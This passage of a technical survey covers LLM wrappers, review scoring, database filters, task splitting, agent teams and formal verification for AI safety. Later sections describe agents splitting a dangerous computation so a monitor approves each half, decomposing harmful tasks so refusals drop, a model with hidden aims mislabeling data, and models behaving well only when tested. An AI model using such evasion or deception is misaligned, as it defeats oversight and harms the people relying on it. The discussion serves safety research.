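| One statement per group | 3.14 (30) | 3.28 (23) | 3.02 (17) | 2.79 (37) |
| Single prompt with all texts | 2.76 (65) | 3.10 (36) | 2.75 (39) | 3.06 (13) |
| Single prompt with topic only | 2.58 (68) | 2.77 (41) | 3.15 (19) | 2.54 (32) |

PROSE had the highest average rating every time, by 6 to 40 percent, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant. The two exceptions were on the obesity drug, where the prompt with no reviews also did better than the one with all of them. A good average rating is therefore weak evidence that a method used the reviews.

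The comparison was somewhat unfair to PROSE. The single-prompt methods got the best possible assignment of people to statements according to the second prompt's ratings, while PROSE kept its own assignment. Assigning people the same way for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15 percent. The method with five statements also used two to three times as many words as the others.

By these ratings, all four PROSE slates violated the exact axiom, since a single alternative with enough support is a violation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only a weaker version of the axiom when queries are inexact. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the program that Boehmer and colleagues ran, because it requires the wrapper to request statements of every length up to the word limit. To save money, they tried only 17 lengths for the drugs and 12 for Bowling Green.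 Even so, each run took between 31 and 65 minutes and processed 10 to 25 million input tokens.

The slates are uneven. The first one for the birth control pill includes two nearly identical statements that the pill works well once the initial side effects pass, and another that is just the word "Disappointing." Boehmer and colleagues attribute the repetition to the order of the search. The search first selects a short statement that a few people rate very highly and removes those people from the pool. A longer statement for the whole group then lacks enough support, so the search selects another short one instead.

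They checked the two rating prompts against real votes in the full Bowling Green data, using the 51 people who had voted for at least five comments by others and against at least five. For 43 of the 51 (84 percent), each prompt gave a higher average rating to the comments the person had voted for. This is an easy test, because it averages five comments on each side and asks only which average is higher. It gives little information about the largest error in a single rating, which the theorem uses.

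Boehmer and colleagues describe the two prompts as relatively independent, because the sizes of the gaps that each prompt found between liked and disliked comments had a correlation of only 0.13. But each prompt got eight people wrong, and four people were in both groups, where about one would be expected if the failures were independent. Although these numbers are small, the overlap suggests that the prompt judging PROSE shares some of the mistakes of the prompt inside it, which would make PROSE's results look better than they are.

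### Scoring real reviews

Lu and colleagues tested one consequence of their peer-prediction theorem, that making a review worse should lower its average score. They used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, when few reviewers used language models. They also used about 198,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants.

In each trial, they scored a review against another review of the same paper or restaurant. They then deleted every other sentence or every other judgment from the first review, or replaced it with a review of something else, and scored the result. The average score fell in every case, although one method of computing the score did poorly on Yelp when they deleted judgments.

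They also replaced human reviews of papers with ones by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The average score fell by 2.9 points for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5. When the score counted only what a review added to the paper's abstract, the drops were 5.4 and 9.2 points. Individual results varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 15 points for the version that used the abstract. Assuming a bell curve, which the differences roughly followed, GPT-4's review would still score higher than the human one about 36 percent of the time. Averaging over 20 papers would reduce that to about 5 percent. The theorem concerns only expected scores, so it allows this much noise, but if a reviewer were paid for a single review, the amount would depend heavily on chance.

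*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared a closely related peer prediction score with a simpler method, having GPT-4o grade each review. On about 180 student reviews of class projects, GPT-4o's grades agreed slightly better with the instructor's (rank correlation 0.54, compared with 0.48 for the peer prediction score). The results were different when the researchers altered reviews from ICLR 2023. The table shows the change in the average score, in standard deviations.

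| Change to the review | Peer prediction score | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review based only on the abstract | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Add meaningless stock sentences | −0.07 | +0.11 |

GPT-4o was much better at detecting missing sentences, but it gave higher ratings to a review by a model that had seen only the abstract, and to reviews that had been reworded or padded. None of these changes raised the peer prediction score. This supports the part of the theorem under which other texts shouldn't earn a higher score, but only for a few simple manipulations. Lu and colleagues say that more sophisticated ones remain unstudied.

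Xu and colleagues also found that several large models scored higher than the human reviewers, even when the score discounted the abstract. The human reviewers scored higher only when it also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that human reviewers leave out points the authors have already made, while models repeat them. A reviewer paid by the simpler scores could then earn more by submitting a model's review. If every reviewer did so with the same model, that model's reviews might get the highest scores.

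Neither study paid reviewers according to these scores. The experiments test the scoring formula on existing text, so they don't show whether paying by score would make reviewers more careful or lead them to tailor their reviews to the formula.

### Filters in commercial databases

Database companies have a strong reason to use cascades, because one filter on a table with a million rows can trigger hundreds of thousands of model calls. Liskowski and Schmaus of Snowflake describe two methods designed for the company's Cortex AISQL, which lets customers put plain-language questions inside ordinary database queries.

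The first is the batch-by-batch cascade described earlier, which lets users set targets for both precision and recall. Both matter because later steps of a query use the filter's output. Suppose 1,000 rows match and a filter has 95 percent recall but 30 percent precision. It passes on 950 correct rows and more than 2,200 wrong ones, which distort the counts and joins that follow.

The stated guarantee is that each target holds with probability at least 1 − δ, measured against the large model's labels. Since either target can fail, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The 90 percent in the earlier example of ten machines therefore falls to 80 percent. Marchant and colleagues' criticism of the analysis, mentioned in the section on audits, would weaken the guarantee further.

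In the second method, the user chooses how much to weigh errors against the cost of calling the large model, instead of setting accuracy targets. The wrapper learns from a sample how much to rely on the small model's scores. This suits users who don't know what accuracy they can achieve on their data, but the method loses the guarantee.

On six benchmarks, both methods reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 at their best settings. To reach that score, the second method needed up to 58 percent fewer calls to the large model than LOTUS's cascade. A customer without labeled data wouldn't know which settings were best. The benchmarks ran in a production database engine, but the paper describes the methods only as designed for and evaluated in Cortex AISQL, not as used in customers' queries.

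Liskowski and Schmaus also describe a different approach, demonstrated in Google's BigQuery and AlloyDB databases. It trains a small model to replace the large one completely, and falls back on the large one when a rule of thumb suggests quality is too low. This can cut costs by a factor of ten or more. According to Liskowski and Schmaus, whose employer competes with Google, the approach has no statistical guarantee of precision or recall.

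## Comparisons with trusting one model end to end

The clinician could skip the wrapper, give one strong model all 10,000 abstracts and tools for reading files, and accept the list it returns. This end-to-end use takes much less work to set up. Whether a wrapper is worth the extra work depends on how much accuracy it adds and on what the clinician would otherwise have to take on trust.

### What each approach takes on trust

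End-to-end use requires the clinician to trust both the model's competence and its aims. The model has to understand the question, read the last abstract as carefully as the first, and aim for a complete list rather than one that only looks complete.

A wrapper replaces some of this trust with trust in other things. If code checks every answer, the user relies on the specification and the checker. If the guarantee comes from a calibration sample, the user relies on the sample being representative and correctly labeled. If the wrapper splits the task, the user relies on correct answers to the pieces combining into a correct result. Both approaches rely on the company that runs the model to keep the text confidential and not to change the model without notice.

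Some guarantees don't require splitting the task. If the clinician treats every abstract missing from the single model's list as a "no", they can check a random 300 of the 10,000 labels and get the same bound on the error rate as for the loop. Lean checks a proof the same way whether one model wrote it or thousands did. But checking the output afterward can't add guarantees about how it was produced. If one prompt held every abstract, no later check could prove that text hidden in one had not affected the labels of the others, or make the output differentially private.

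### When splitting a task helps

Chen and colleagues tested how splitting a task affects error, with pieces ranging from small ones to the whole task in a single call. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Smaller pieces reduced the models' error in counting the digits in a 200-character string and in sorting 200 numbers.

The results were different for finding one fact in a long text. The text listed passcodes to various objects, such as a red lock or a green door, and the question asked for one of them, such as the passcode to the red door. The wrapper cut the text into overlapping chunks, asked about each one separately, and took the most common passcode among the replies. With large chunks, the model sometimes missed the right sentence. With small chunks, more of the calls lacked the right sentence, and the smaller Llama model sometimes returned the passcode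 to a similar object instead of replying that it didn't know. The smaller model's error was therefore lowest at an intermediate chunk size. The larger Llama model made this mistake far less often, so smaller chunks mostly helped it.

Even a low rate of false finds can produce more wrong replies than right ones. A text of 20,000 characters makes 79 chunks of 500 characters if each overlaps half of the next. If 5 percent of the calls return a wrong passcode, about four replies will be wrong, while only one or two chunks contain the full sentence with the right passcode. All three models are more than two years old, so the best chunk size for a current model could be very different.

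Splitting also uses more input tokens, because every call repeats the instructions. With 500 tokens of instructions and 300 per abstract, labeling 10,000 abstracts one at a time takes 8 million input tokens, and labeling them in groups of ten takes 3.5 million. But separate calls can run at the same time. Chen and colleagues' counting wrapper was fastest with the input split into four pieces when four calls could run at once.

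In longer chains, small errors can grow. Chen and colleagues had a model calculate a variable from four others, each of those from four more, and so on. Suppose each calculation adds an error of at most 1 and doesn't magnify the errors in its inputs. They prove that the final error is at most the total number of routes from all the variables to the answer. With five levels and six variables per level, at most 23 variables affect the answer, but the bound is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341. The final error can be that large if every step is an addition and every error is in the same direction.

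In a related task, the models invented clues. Chen and colleagues told the model to copy clues exactly, and had ordinary code discard any that didn't match the source. This made the results much more accurate and guaranteed that every clue in the list appeared in the text. They compared versions of these longer wrappers with one another, not with a single call.

MAKER and LEAD, described earlier, show how much step-by-step wrappers can do with newer models. But a short program can solve the puzzles they used, so a single model that can write and run code would presumably do just as well. PROSE also did better than a single prompt, but only according to a model's ratings.

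### When a better model helps more

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested several wrappers in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level math problems. Each run had one graphics processor and five hours. The basic wrapper made eight attempts at each problem and took a vote that gave more weight to confident answers.

| Model and method | Problems solved | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, eight attempts | 39.3 | 21 |
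| gpt-oss-120b, three mixtures of prompts | 40, 40 and 38 | 1 each |
| gpt-oss-120b, eight "write code first" prompts | 37.7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, three attempts | 28.3 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 31.0 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 26 | 1 |

The larger model solved about eight more problems than the smaller one, a bigger gain than any change of prompt produced. The smaller model did worse with 32 attempts than with eight, which Nitarach attributes to the shorter time available for each attempt.

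Nitarach also concludes that more varied prompts made the results steadily worse, but two of the three prompt mixtures beat the ordinary prompt's average. Scores for the ordinary prompt ranged from 34 to 42, so one run per mixture isn't enough to detect a gain or loss of a point or two.

The proposed explanation is that the attempts were already uncorrelated, leaving nothing for varied prompts to improve. This rests on a faulty calculation. For each problem with v right answers in N attempts, Nitarach estimates the correlation as

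[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)].

This simplifies to −1/(N − 1) for every v between 1 and N − 1, so eight attempts always give −0.143. The estimates depend only on the number of attempts and contain no information about shared errors.

A better way of choosing among the answers might have helped. The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by the larger model included a right answer to about 45.5 of 50 problems, and 100 attempts included one for about 49. The best vote, which used eight attempts, scored 42. Part of the gap arises because eight attempts are less likely than 20 to include a right answer, but in other cases a wrong answer probably outvoted a right one. Nitarach suggests running code to check answers against the problem's conditions, but didn't test this.

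Every entry in the table used voting, so the study compares models and wrappers but doesn't test one call to a model on its own. Its results agree with those on Colombian law, where the best model beat a vote among 15. If a user can afford a better model, it is usually worth trying before a more elaborate vote. In generate-and-check, however, a stronger model produces an answer that passes the check sooner, but the checker is still needed.

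### Teams that acted less safely than one agent

A common alternative to a fixed wrapper is a team of models that divide up the work themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, all running the same Claude model. The team's project manager split a programming job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. Each arrangement usually had about 30 runs.

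In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents could not meet both goals on the 100 test patients, so they had to choose which to miss. Of those patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

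With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for one agent, or for a team on another task, therefore doesn't predict how a team will behave.

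Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams tested the finished program less often, noticed fewer missed patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across all five models and fell to 4 after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviors. The adjustment can't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, and the model that labeled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The same behaviors explained much less of the gap on the news task.

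A group chat and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, who was a coder responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, but left Opus 4.6 teams about 8 points short of it on the news task. The experiments cover only Claude models. The goals also conflicted by design, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary work.

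Ordinary code could do part of the safety lead's job. A wrapper could test each finished program on labeled patients the coders had never seen and reject it if it missed too many sepsis cases. But a person would first have to decide that catching sepsis matters more than the budget.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that a system of safe agents can be unsafe. Suppose one agent sends the number 7 and stops, and another runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7 and otherwise stops. Each is safe alone, but together they run the program. If the second agent instead runs the program only when it receives an 8, the pair is safe, so a list of approved agents cannot determine which pairs are safe.

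Agents can also split a dangerous computation so that none of them runs a dangerous program. One runs the first half and passes the result to another, which runs the second half. Even a monitor that can recognize every dangerous program will approve an agent's half if it sees only that agent. It has to see both agents to have a chance of catching them.

Splitting a task can also hide its purpose from the model. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88 to 96 percent of harmful tasks when given the whole task, but 6 to 17 percent when separate sessions each received a harmless-looking part. A wrapper that gives each call as little information as possible limits the damage from hidden instructions, but it may also remove the context a model needs to recognize harm.

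Guarantees about format or agreement don't constrain a model's aims. A model that aimed to protect a drug's reputation could answer "yes" or "no" in the required form every time and still choose which abstracts to mislabel. The clinician's sample limits only the number of errors. If 100 of the 10,000 abstracts match, and the clinician finds from a sample that fewer than 1 percent of labels are wrong, there could still be 99 wrong labels, enough to hide every matching trial but one.

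*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes proofs that hold whatever the model's aims are, because the surrounding software restricts the actions the model can take. These proofs cover only properties that the software can express in terms of actions and the system's state. They could rule out writing to a forbidden file, for example, but not giving bad medical advice in an ordinary reply. They also apply to a mathematical model of the software, not the running program.

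Checking actions one at a time also has limits. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely. The main evidence comes from a single study, though two other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

### The dispute over proofs for AI safety

Some researchers want proofs to cover an AI system's effects on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building such systems from three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

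Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't give enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. They add that explicit specifications would let regulators and the public challenge the assumptions, and that rival countries could check a proof without trusting each other.

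The main objection is that the world is hard to describe in this way. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, where scientists don't know what much of our RNA does. It supports verified software but argues that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

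Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound falls quickly, to 37 percent after 1,000 steps if ε is one in 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is much harder for an economy than for a machine.

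They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might try. Their third reply is more convincing: every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them.

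Human wishes are hard to specify for a different reason. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for that substitute. When the parts of a system are too hard to define, they suggest specifying the behavior of the whole. For example, engineers can require that a self-driving car hit nothing, even if they can't define exactly what its camera software should recognize as a pedestrian. They also expect AI to help write specifications, though the evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have valid syntax but often have the wrong meaning.

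Other critics argue that the limits are mathematical. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent with unlimited memory and time, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. An algorithm exists for agents with fixed limits on memory and time, but in the worst case it probably takes impractically long. Young likewise argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behavior faces fundamental barriers. He reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

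These results concern methods that must handle every possible case, so they don't rule out designing a particular system to make a proof easy. For example, the loop that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't run a dangerous program, because the wrapper never runs anything the model writes. A checker can also reject whatever it can't prove safe, but some safe programs will then fail the check, as the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) indicates.

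Since 2024, the verifier has improved far more than the other two parts. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees took highly specialized work even for simple properties of software, and they hoped AI would automate much of it. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, described earlier, show this now happening on a large scale. But those proofs needed only a model of a processor and an operating system, and a specification that rules out crashes, so they don't show that anyone can model a hospital or define harm.

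Both sides can therefore agree on a good deal of narrower work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proofs that an agent can operate only within approved systems and that access controls hold under all conditions, but acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research topic and notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules. For a DNA synthesizer, both sides could agree on proving that its software refuses every sequence on a list, since that is a problem about code. Proving that no sequence it accepts could harm anyone would require the biology that the critics say is missing.

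Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining proofs with testing and with monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong. They note that shutting a system down isn't always a safe response. A self-driving car whose controller switches off in traffic is dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can stop it safely.
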